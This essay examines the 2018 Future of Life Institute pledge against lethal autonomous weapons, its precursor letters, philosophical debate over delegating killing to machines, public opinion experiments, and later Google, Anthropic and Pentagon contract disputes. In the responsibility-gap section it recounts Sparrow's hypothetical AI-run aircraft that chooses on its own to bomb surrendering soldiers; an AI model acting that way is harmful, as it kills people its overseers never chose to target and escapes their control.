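# The 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge and the principle that a machine should never decide to kill

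## How the pledge came about and what it says

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is a three-paragraph public statement whose signatories promise to have no part in weapons that choose and kill people by themselves. It also calls on governments to pass laws against such weapons. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the institute (FLI), announced the pledge in Stockholm on 18 July 2018, during the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main research meetings. Google DeepMind signed as a company, and its three founders signed individually, as did Elon Musk and Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google. The promise is based on a moral premise, the no-delegation principle: "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine."

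A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks people without a human making or authorising the final decision. The usual contrast is with the remotely piloted armed drones that air forces already fly. Such a drone may hold its course on its own, but a crew watches the camera feed, picks the target and fires. If software instead compares the feed with a stored description and fires on a match, the same aircraft becomes an autonomous weapon. Because the difference lies in software and procedure, an outsider may not be able to tell the two apart by looking at the hardware.

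FLI is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. In its report on the pledge, Fortune (2018) named Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda as board members. They sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, which did not govern the institute. The law the signatories wanted would most likely have come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 UN treaty that states have used to restrict mines, blinding lasers and other arms. Its members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a few objectors can hold up everyone else. In December 2016 they agreed to open formal talks on autonomous weapons.

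### From open letters to a promise

The campaign among AI researchers began three years before Stockholm. On 28 July 2015, at that year's IJCAI in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales presented an open letter that FLI had helped to organise. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the first signers.

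The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argued against these weapons mostly on grounds of economics and proliferation. It warned that because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or costly materials, every significant military would mass-produce them once one major power pushed ahead, and they would reach the black market as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The letter covered machines such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit pre-set criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. The signers granted that there were arguments on both sides, since machines could spare the owner's soldiers but thereby make it easier to go to war. They also worried that AI weapons would tarnish their field and provoke a public backlash against the rest of it.

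Signatories of the 2015 open letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which excludes defensive systems and anything under adequate human control. A copy circulated by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives a later count of 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories did not commit to any action themselves. The closest statement to a commitment was that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons", which describes the profession but does not bind its members.

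Walsh organised the next letter, in August 2017, and this time sought signatures from company founders. He released it at IJCAI in Melbourne to coincide with the first meeting of the CCW's new expert group, due on 21 August, but the UN had postponed the meeting to November because a few states had not paid their contributions. The press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), counted 116 founders from 26 countries and presented the letter as the first joint stance by AI and robotics companies. Until then, only Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian firm, had formally called for a ban. Other counts differ. The institute's page for the letter shows 110 signatures, and *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017) mentions nearly 100 companies. The signatories included Musk, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, and the deep-learning pioneers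 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

The founders wrote more cautiously than their publicity suggested. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), they said they felt "especially responsible" because others might turn their technology into weapons. They offered the diplomats technical advice and implored them to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The word "ban" appears only in the press release, as Fortune (2017) pointed out. The founders made no promises about their own products.

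In spring 2018 some of the same researchers tried to pressure one institution, the leading South Korean university KAIST. In February it had opened a research centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company, to apply AI to defence. *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University* (Meyer, 2018) cited local reports that the centre would produce software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. The reports looked worse because Hanwha built cluster munitions and an autonomous sentry robot, the SGR-A1, and Norway had excluded it from a state investment fund in 2008. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* reported that Walsh had been asking KAIST for clarity since early March.

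On 4 April he and more than 50 colleagues from 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST. They would not visit it, host its staff or join its research projects until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduced their letter.

KAIST answered within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban*. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, denied intending to develop such weapons and repeated the researchers' phrase about human control. Walsh at first said this left "some questions unanswered", because he had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. The researchers nevertheless accepted the commitment and lifted the boycott on 9 April, as Times Higher Education's *Korean university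 ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* also reported.

The boycotting researchers got the statement they demanded in less than a week. Whether the boycott stopped any weapon is much less clear. KAIST maintained that it had never planned one, and the researchers had not asked for an inspection or an end to the work with Hanwha. Still, for a few days they had limited their own conduct as well as criticising KAIST's.

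The pledge made that kind of commitment general. *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), a news report carried by the US defence information centre DSIAC, noted as new that people who had earlier asked the UN for rules were now each promising not to develop the weapons themselves. Tegmark described this as a shift "from talk to action" on a policy that politicians had failed to put into effect. His complaint had some basis. After the CCW meeting of November 2017, Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will had written, in a passage Conn quoted, that the vast majority of states were ready to act but could not "because a minority opposes it".

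### The text, clause by clause

The signatories begin by accepting that AI will play a growing part in military systems, and write that there is an urgent need to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. The pledge therefore does not rule out all defence work, and a company that sells logistics software or a piloted drone to an army has not obviously broken it.

The pledge then says that a machine should never decide to kill. It makes no exception for self-defence, for a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, or for a war against an enemy who already fields lethal autonomous weapons.

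The pledge's moral reason is that people should not let machines take decisions to kill "for which others – or nobody – will be culpable". That phrase covers two wrongs. Someone who never chose the target, such as a technician, may be blamed, or there may be a responsibility gap, in which a machine kills wrongly and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Walsh offered a different objection on the day of the announcement, that machines "do not have the ethics" to decide who lives and who dies. His objection would still apply if the law always named a responsible commander, whereas the pledge's might not.

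The pledge gives more space to the pragmatic reasons. The signatories argue that autonomous weapons would be "dangerously destabilizing for every country and individual" because they remove "the risk, attributability, and difficulty" of killing. Ordinarily an attacker has to endanger his own people, leaves witnesses, and needs many others who are willing to take part. A weapon that removes all these obstacles suits both assassins and governments that want to attack their own citizens. The pledge mentions surveillance and data systems because a database of faces or phone locations could supply such weapons with a list of targets.

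The signatories also warn of an arms race. They say these weapons have "characteristics quite different" from nuclear, chemical and biological ones, but don't say what those characteristics are. The 2015 letter suggests they meant that the weapons are cheap and need no scarce ingredient that could be controlled. That letter warned that a "major military power" might set off the race, while the 2018 pledge warns that "a single group" might. The signatories add that the world lacks the technical tools and the institutions to manage such a race, which seems to admit that nobody yet knew how to verify a limit on software. Tegmark told the press that the weapons were "as disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons" and deserved the same treatment. His position is compatible with the pledge, but if autonomous weapons differ from biological ones as the pledge says, the success of the bioweapons ban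 is weaker evidence that a ban on autonomous weapons would work.

In the last paragraph, the signatories call on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons". As in 2017, they do not use the word "ban", although UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations and signed the pledge, described the pledge as a commitment to seek one. A government could answer the call with a treaty that prohibits some systems and regulates others. Because such rules are "currently" absent, the signatories promise to hold themselves to a high standard and "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. The promise is a stopgap until states act. They also invite companies, leaders and everyone else to join.

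### What it covers and what it leaves out

The pledge defines the weapons as ones "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". Read literally, that would include a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an order. Conn (2018) used a narrower definition in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, FLI's press release for the announcement. Under that definition, the weapon must be able to identify, target and kill a person with no human "in-the-loop", meaning that no person makes the final decision to authorise lethal force. Conn expressly excluded the drones in use at the time, because humans controlled them, and systems that only defend against other weapons, because "lethal" implies killing a human.

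This reading is sensible, and probably the one most signatories had in mind, but the exclusions are in the press release, not in the text people signed. The pledge also omits the phrase "meaningful human control", which both the 2015 letter and the KAIST boycott had used. Suppose software proposes a target and an officer approves it after a two-second glance. A person has made the final decision, so the weapon falls outside the pledge on Conn's definition. Under the older phrase, one could at least ask whether such a glance amounts to control.

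The larger gap is that the text does not define "support". The word might mean money, components or public endorsement. It might also cover a company that rents computing power to a defence ministry, or one that sells a general-purpose AI model which the buyer later builds into a weapon. That last case was remote in 2018, and the drafters may not have thought of it.

The pledge sets no term, so a signatory cannot tell whether the promise lasts for life, for the length of a job, or until there is a treaty. It has no monitor and no penalty. It also describes no way to withdraw, so a company whose policy changes can stay on the list without saying that it has left. The KAIST letter, though hasty, had specified both a sanction and the condition for lifting it. The pledge is enforced, if at all, by the risk of embarrassment, because the names are public and a journalist or an employee can hold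 signatories to their promise.

### Who signed

At the announcement, Conn counted over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries, and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries. UNA-UK later reported over 230 organisations and over 3,000 individuals, and by April 2026 the pledge's page showed 5,218 signatures. FLI dates that page 6 June 2018, six weeks before the Stockholm announcement. It may have begun collecting names then, but its page dates are unreliable, since it dates the 2015 letter February 2016. FLI has also edited the page since. A note separate from the pledge itself now lists 30 countries that support a ban, up from 26 when the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) reprinted the text in July 2018.

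The signatory totals should be read with care, because signing takes little more than typing a name into a web form. The list of organisations under the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* includes two companies twice and one entry that reads only "founder". The individual signatories include a baker, a motorcycle mechanic and a ballet dancer. There is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but they were unlikely to be offered work by an arms manufacturer.

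The important signatories are people who could build the weapons or the software inside them. They include Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg, the founders of DeepMind; Musk and Dean; Bengio and Russell; Donald Knuth, perhaps the most revered living computer scientist; and Rick Smith, chief executive of the Taser maker Axon. Besides DeepMind, the organisations that signed include University College London, the Vector Institute in Toronto, Bengio's institute in Montreal, Clearpath Robotics, the XPRIZE Foundation and the European Association for Artificial Intelligence.

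OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and IBM did not sign as organisations, and neither did any large arms maker. Google, which had published its own AI Principles in June 2018, appears only through DeepMind, although dozens of Google engineers signed in their own names. So did employees of Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and IBM, and a researcher at the French defence company Thales. These individual signatures do not commit the signatories' employers. Musk's signature likewise does not commit SpaceX, Tesla or OpenAI, which his entry lists among the companies he founded or co-founded but which did not sign themselves.

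## Whether a machine may be given the decision to kill

The pledge's central sentence is easy to agree with, partly because people can read it in several ways, which permit different weapons. Some take it to mean that a human must choose the particular person or vehicle that the weapon hits (the target-choice reading). Others would let software find the target, as long as a human approves each attack (the approval reading). The loosest reading requires only that some human be answerable for every death, whoever or whatever picked the target (the answerability reading).

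| Weapon | Target-choice reading | Approval reading | Answerability reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile that follows a truck the pilot has selected | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the pilot or a superior answers for it |
| Software that finds trucks, with an officer approving each strike | Forbidden if the officer only confirms the software's choice | Allowed | Allowed if the officer had the time and information to judge |
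| A drone that hunts one known truck and strikes on finding it | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if the sender answers for it |
| A drone that strikes any truck of a given type | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if the sender answers for it |

Under the answerability reading, even a strike by a piloted drone can violate the principle if a government conceals who ordered it. Which reading a person should hold depends on why they accept the principle. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* notes that some arguments from moral duty, as opposed to consequences, support especially strict versions of human control.

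### A loitering munition over a valley

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Bode and colleagues (2023) cite these munitions as an example of systems that could already count as autonomous weapons. One of them, the Israeli Harpy, attacks radar transmitters. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, included it in a list of weapons then in use in his 2013 report to the United Nations.

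Suppose a commander wants to clear the way for her aircraft. At noon she launches such a munition, set to destroy radar vehicles in one valley during the next two hours. At ten past one, a truck she didn't know about switches on its radar. The software matches the signal to one in its stored library, and the munition dives into the truck, killing the three people inside.

Several people had a part in that. Engineers had settled which signals count as an air-defence radar. An intelligence officer had judged that only the enemy used such radars in the valley. The commander had judged that any vehicle of this kind was worth destroying with its crew. The software settled which truck, where and when. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) argues that because of the software's share, no person takes part in the decision to use force. That seems too strong here,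 since the commander plainly decided to use force, though without knowing whom it would kill. Heyns (2017) put it better, writing that humans stay in the wider decision-making loop while a computer plays a significant role in selecting the target and releasing the force.

The target-choice reading forbids the munition, because the commander chose a type of vehicle rather than a particular one. Under the approval reading, whether the munition is allowed depends on whether "attack" means the launch, which she approved, or the dive, which nobody approved. The answerability reading probably allows the munition, because if the truck turns out to belong to a weather service, she or the intelligence officer can explain the mistake and be punished for any carelessness.

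How much of the decision stays with the person launching a munition depends on the limits she sets. If a scout has just reported a truck in a field, and she gives the munition that field and five minutes, she has all but chosen the truck herself. If she gives it a province and a month, she has chosen almost nothing, and by the third week the front may have moved. There is no obvious point between these cases at which the decision passes from her to the machine. A rule that a machine must never decide to kill still has to define that point, which here means setting limits on area, time and type of target.

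### Who answers when nobody chose

*Killer Robots* (2007), by the Monash University philosopher Robert Sparrow, is the best-known defence of the pledge's own moral reason, that a machine's decision to kill may leave nobody culpable. Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He argues that an army treats people "like vermin" if it kills them and nobody will answer for their deaths, and that their relatives are owed an account of who killed them and why. He adds that, in practice, courts cannot prosecute anyone for a war crime if no person is responsible for it.

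Sparrow then imagines an aircraft, run by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He asks who should be tried for the attack. The programmers may have warned the buyer of the risk, and they could not predict the choices of a system that learns, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. An artillery officer answers for shells that land off target, but the more the machine makes its own choices, the less fair it is to punish the commander who sent it. Sparrow thinks destroying the machine would not be punishment, because punishment requires something that can suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but cannot bear the blame themselves.

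The usual objection is that commanders and designers are still responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing accepts the blame in advance for whatever the machine does. Heyns also suggested assigning responsibility before deployment, using recording devices, and reviewing the footage after every killing.

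Sparrow had considered making the commander responsible by decree but thought it unjust to the commander. Consent removes part of that injustice. A minister can agree beforehand to resign, and a state can agree to pay compensation, as an insurer does for other people's accidents. It is harder to see how anyone could agree beforehand to be guilty of a massacre of prisoners that they neither ordered nor foresaw. The law has the same difficulty because, as Heyns pointed out, command responsibility traditionally applies only if a commander knew or should have known that a subordinate planned a crime, and then failed to prevent or punish it.

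So there may be a gap in responsibility, but it is narrower than the pledge's argument requires. Sparrow wrote that weapons which merely pursue a target without immediate human control raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The munition over the valley is much closer to an artillery shell than to his aircraft, since it has no reasons of its own. He also allowed that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, and objected only to weapons for which this is typical. A weapon built on machine learning could well be unpredictable without having anything like a will, but then it seems fair to blame whoever fielded it without being able to predict what it would do.

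Human approval of an attack also does not guarantee that someone is answerable for it. Sparrow described a fighter pilot who acts on a display in which AI software has marked each object as friend or foe. If the software is wrong, the pilot may not deserve the blame, despite having approved the attack.

### What the attacker owes the target

Other defenders of the principle focus on how the attacker treats the person who dies. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that nobody may take a life in war without an informed and considered human decision about it. He draws on the courtroom, where a judge must decide whether a rule fits the case as well as apply it, and due process gives the defendant a right to that consideration. The laws of war require similar judgement, for instance about whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. Asaro concludes that an officer can pass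 the authority to kill to another responsible human, whom the officer must then oversee, but not to an automated process. Kahn (2022) calls this position "Prohibitionism" and grants that its premises are intuitive, but sketches an alternative.

Heyns assumed, for the sake of argument, that machines could obey the laws of war and would save lives on average. He still asked whether it was inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, and held that if it was, no level of technical ability could justify using them. He thought a person had to make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that the machines' algorithms reduce people to data points.

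It is hard to say what victims lose when a machine, rather than a person, decides to kill them. A soldier under a bomb dropped from high altitude gets no individual consideration and no chance to surrender. A frightened conscript who fires at a moving shape has not weighed anyone's worth either. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Jenkins and Purves argue that the supposed moral line between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, examines the appeals to dignity by Asaro, Heyns and Human Rights Watch. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), Sharkey surveys critics who doubt that dignity is enough to justify a ban.

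One reply is to accept the comparison and condemn more weapons. Heyns partly did this when he counted the lack of human judgement among the reasons states banned landmines. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suggest instead that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth. On this view, an army that sends a machine breaks that agreement. The answer is ingenious, but it relies on an agreement that soldiers have never been shown. The commander in the example could also object that she is the human attacker and the munition is only her weapon.

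Heyns objected more narrowly that delegation rules out a moment of deliberation in cases where it may be feasible. This version of the dignity argument is strong against a drone that spends an afternoon hunting men who match a profile, because a person could have reviewed the images. It is much weaker when the decision must be made within seconds.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, look instead at why the attacker kills. They doubt that anyone can write moral judgement down as rules for a computer. In their more original argument, though, they assume a machine could make decisions as good as a human's. Most people would be uneasy about deploying a soldier who goes to war out of racial hatred but kills only lawful targets, or a sociopath who obeys every rule and feels nothing. They argue that an autonomous weapon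 resembles the sociopath because it cannot act for moral reasons.

But not all soldiers in real armies have pure motives. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Purves and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing between failing to screen out every sociopath and adopting a policy of deploying them. They also concede that other considerations can outweigh their objection, for example if the machines make far fewer mistakes. Their argument therefore gives a reason against autonomous weapons, but does not establish the pledge's principle that a machine should never decide to kill.

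*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow and Purves both rely on an incoherent picture of a weapon that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. If the software really decides, it is a moral agent and people can blame it. Otherwise, its outputs carry out decisions that people made for reasons others can examine. Weapons now in service fit the second description better, so the moral question is again about the commander and the limits she set.

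There is still a case for having a person make the final decision to kill. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that the martial virtues remain crucial to ethical decisions in war, and cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine. Those pilots see their targets through a screen, so if Rebera and Wood are right, a person can exercise judgement without being in front of the enemy, as long as they are able to hold fire.

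### A machine that makes fewer mistakes

The roboticist Ronald Arkin begins with how soldiers behave. According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, his main evidence is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. Soldiers admitted to war crimes, had seen others that nobody reported, and were often unsure what counted as a war crime. Arkin asks only that a robot behave better than the average soldier, not that it be morally perfect.

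His design includes an "ethical governor", software that checks an intended attack against coded versions of the laws of war and the mission's rules, and blocks the attack if it would break them. The robot would feel no panic or desire for revenge. It would also have no life to protect, so it could approach an unknown figure and fire only after being fired upon, whereas a soldier might shoot at once. *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) also finds strong moral reasons to continue developing these weapons.

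Heyns accepted that machines might sometimes do better than people, but doubted that they could recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier, or weigh civilian deaths against a military gain, which the law leaves to the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". He thought a system that only returned fire on a conventional battlefield might comply with the law, but one that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. He was judging the technology of 2013, and objections of this kind stop applying as the technology improves.

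*Crimes of dispassion* argues that the case for humane robots is too abstract and idealised, a criticism that better sensors would not remove. A robot's lack of anger does nothing to prevent a massacre that begins with an order. The paper holds that autonomous weapons dehumanise both the people who use them and the people they kill, because they amplify the effects of authorisation and routine, which already erode moral restraint.

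Suppose that human crews wrongly kill someone in 40 of every 1,000 strikes and a machine does so in 10, and that the strikes are otherwise alike. Someone who decides by counting harms would choose the machine, because it avoids 30 wrongful strikes. On the target-choice and approval readings, the principle forbids using the machine, even if it erred only once in 1,000 strikes. On the answerability reading, the principle allows it as long as someone answers for the 10 wrongful strikes that remain.

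Defenders of the principle have a way to reduce the number of extra wrongful strikes. Asaro proposed that if software becomes better than people at telling civilians from fighters, armies should use it to advise them. If crews advised this way erred in 15 strikes per 1,000 (also an invented figure), keeping the human would lead to 5 extra wrongful strikes instead of 30. But the crew needs time and a working radio link, and Sparrow expected faster combat and enemy jamming to force humans out of the decision. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) examines teams that combine a machine's precision with a human's grasp of the situation. Alexander, a US Navy officer, is sceptical that autonomous weapons will shield the people who work with them, and describes these people's position as "moral enmeshment".

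The total number of wrongful strikes also depends on how many strikes are made. A government may use a machine more often if it is cheap and puts no crew at risk. With the same invented rates, 4,000 machine strikes produce as many wrongful ones as 1,000 human strikes, and more than 4,000 would produce a higher total. Heyns similarly argued that fewer casualties in each conflict could still mean more casualties overall.

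The pledge's pragmatic reasons matter here because none of them depends on machines being inaccurate. The strongest objection to Arkin's case is that killing becomes too easy, above all for rulers. Heyns repeated the remark that robots do not stage coups, and accuracy makes this worse, because a precise weapon lets a tyrant kill exactly the people he wants dead. The objection that attackers no longer risk their own lives also holds, but remotely piloted drones already remove most of that risk, so it is a weak argument against autonomy in particular.

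Autonomous weapons could make killings easier or harder to attribute. A robot can keep a better record than a soldier, as Heyns noted, but an assassin will presumably switch the recorder off. Greater accuracy would probably worsen the arms race, since armies compete harder for a weapon that works. Sparrow thought that once one nation fielded weapons without human oversight, all the others would have a powerful incentive to follow. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* adds the danger of failures that cascade at machine speed, which two systems could set off by interacting even if each is accurate on its own. The moral case on the APA blog expressly sets arms races aside, so it does not answer these concerns. The concerns are predictions about consequences, and they can justify strict limits without showing that delegation is wrong in itself.

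### Whether the public fears error or delegation

Opinion polls usually find majorities against "killer robots", but a simple for-or-against question cannot show whether people object to delegating the decision to kill or expect the machine to hit the wrong people. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's *Algorithmic Aversion?* describes an experiment that separates these objections. In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, a Nigerian insurgent group. In the story, a commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one.

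The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. The first was told nothing about error rates. The second read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. The third read the same and was also assured that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. The fourth read that the remote-controlled drone was somewhat more likely to make that mistake, and the fifth read that it was much more likely to.

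Only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone when given no information on errors. Learning that the risks were equal doubled the odds of choosing it, which implies a share of about 13 per cent. When the human-piloted drone was somewhat more error-prone, the odds rose another tenfold, bringing the share to roughly 60 per cent. A larger safety advantage did not significantly increase the odds further, and the assurance about officers made no detectable difference.

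A separate sample of 300 people put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Much of the apparent moral opposition therefore rests on an expectation of error, but not all of it. Nearly nine in ten still wanted a human pilot when the machine was no worse, and by the same arithmetic about a third did even when it was much safer. Those people chose as the no-delegation principle would require, though some may not have believed the figures.

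Philosophers' arguments about dignity get less support from the people surveyed. A month later the researchers questioned 836 of the participants again, and those who were more concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But that link depended on the error rates, and many participants set the concern aside once the machine was safer. In a separate sample of 1,037 people, 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot, but 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity.

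The Boko Haram scenario may have raised support for the machine, since people tend to approve more of strikes on terrorists. *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the kind of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, but people in all four countries responded in similar ways to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target.

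## What the signatories did when the promise was tested

When Google DeepMind signed the pledge in 2018, it already had a stricter promise from its owner. TIME reported that when Google bought the company in 2014, DeepMind's leaders made it agree that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. That condition covered logistics software and piloted drones as well as autonomous weapons, so the pledge added no new restriction. DeepMind's leaders also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used their work. The board met once, and Google soon replaced it with a company-wide policy, its AI Principles.

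Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after staff protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video with AI. Roughly 4,000 employees petitioned against the work and Google let the contract expire, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. In the principles, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone do so. It said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

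This exclusion was wider than the pledge because it covered weapons that a human aims and fires. But it left out general-purpose models, whoever bought them, because injury is not their principal purpose, whereas the pledge also forbids "support". Google said the factors it would weigh in each case included whether it was supplying a general tool or building something custom.

### From the staff letter to the revised principles

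DeepMind gradually lost the independence it would have needed to enforce the 2014 condition. Its leaders failed to win more autonomy in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged it with another research team, Google Brain. Meanwhile, Google's cloud business was selling DeepMind's technology to governments and militaries, including Israel's defence ministry.

On 16 May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the staff, signed an internal letter of protest. They asked their leaders to investigate whether militaries and arms makers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a body to prevent future military use. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, replied at a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service legally bound its cloud customers.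 Four people told TIME that the leaders had met none of the requests by August.

The staff were asking about what Google sells, but Ibrahim had talked about what DeepMind builds. She had also pointed to the terms of service, but several Google employees told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of what government customers did on its cloud and so might never learn that one had broken the terms. One DeepMind employee said of military contracts that "this isn't really our decision any more".

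On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its exclusions for weapons and surveillance. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who had signed the pledge, explained the change in a blog post, *Responsible AI* (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, nearly as pervasive as mobile phones, and that governments and standards bodies now published their own frameworks. They also wrote that there was a global competition, which democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should together build AI that "supports national security". Google would now judge each project by whether its benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks, while staying consistent with international law and human rights. It would still consider whether a project needed custom work or only widely available technology.

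Of these reasons, only competition bears on weapons, since the spread of a technology is no argument for arming it. Hassabis and Manyika did not mention the pledge. They did not strictly need to, because a person can keep a promise that his employer does not share. But the exclusion had made Hassabis's promise easy to keep, because Google could not ask him to break it while the exclusion was in place.

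### The Pentagon asks for "all lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By early 2026 the Pentagon was demanding "all lawful use" terms, which let a government use a model for any purpose it considers legal. No US law bans autonomous weapons, so a supplier that accepts these terms without an exception has not ruled out the use of its model in such weapons.

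Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is not among the organisations that signed the pledge, refused to drop two exceptions, one for mass domestic surveillance and one for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive set out its position on 26 February, the day before a Pentagon deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that officials had threatened to remove Anthropic from their systems, to label it a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling industrial production, to force the exceptions out. He said the company could not "in good conscience" agree (Fortune, 2026).

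He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but he objected to fully autonomous weapons only because today's models are "simply not reliable enough" and proper guardrails do not yet exist. He thought such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. A signatory could not have made that offer, because the pledge forbids taking part in development. The company that lost the most by refusing therefore did not hold the principle that a machine should never decide to kill, and its objection to the weapons will lapse if the models and guardrails become good enough.

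The Pentagon applied the label it had threatened to use and told defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued. Meanwhile, OpenAI made its own agreement, which it said protected the same limits.

Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models, took Anthropic's side. He posted publicly against using AI for lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In March, at the request of DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner, he signed an amicus brief, a submission by outsiders to a court, supporting Anthropic's case. Much of what the public knows about the argument inside Google comes from Turner, who later published *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* and a longer essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Turner was a campaigner in these events, and his accounts argue for his side. But the New York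 Times also reported on the brief's effect, writing on 18 March that the Google signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company.

On 27 April, Google amended its Pentagon contract to make Gemini available on classified networks, Tom's Hardware reported. The armed forces use these networks to plan missions and select targets. The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", terms as broad as those OpenAI and xAI had already granted, according to Reuters. More than 580 Google employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, had just urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work.

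The public knows the contract's wording only from the press. In the version quoted by eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, the parties agree that the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for," autonomous weapons (including target selection) or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

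The agreement says "should not", which expresses a hope, rather than the "shall not" that contracts normally use to create a duty. Even with a firmer verb, the parties did not define "appropriate", so the Pentagon would presumably interpret it. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Because classified networks have no connection to the public internet, Google cannot see what anyone there asks the model to do, and it can neither check nor enforce the understanding in its agreement.

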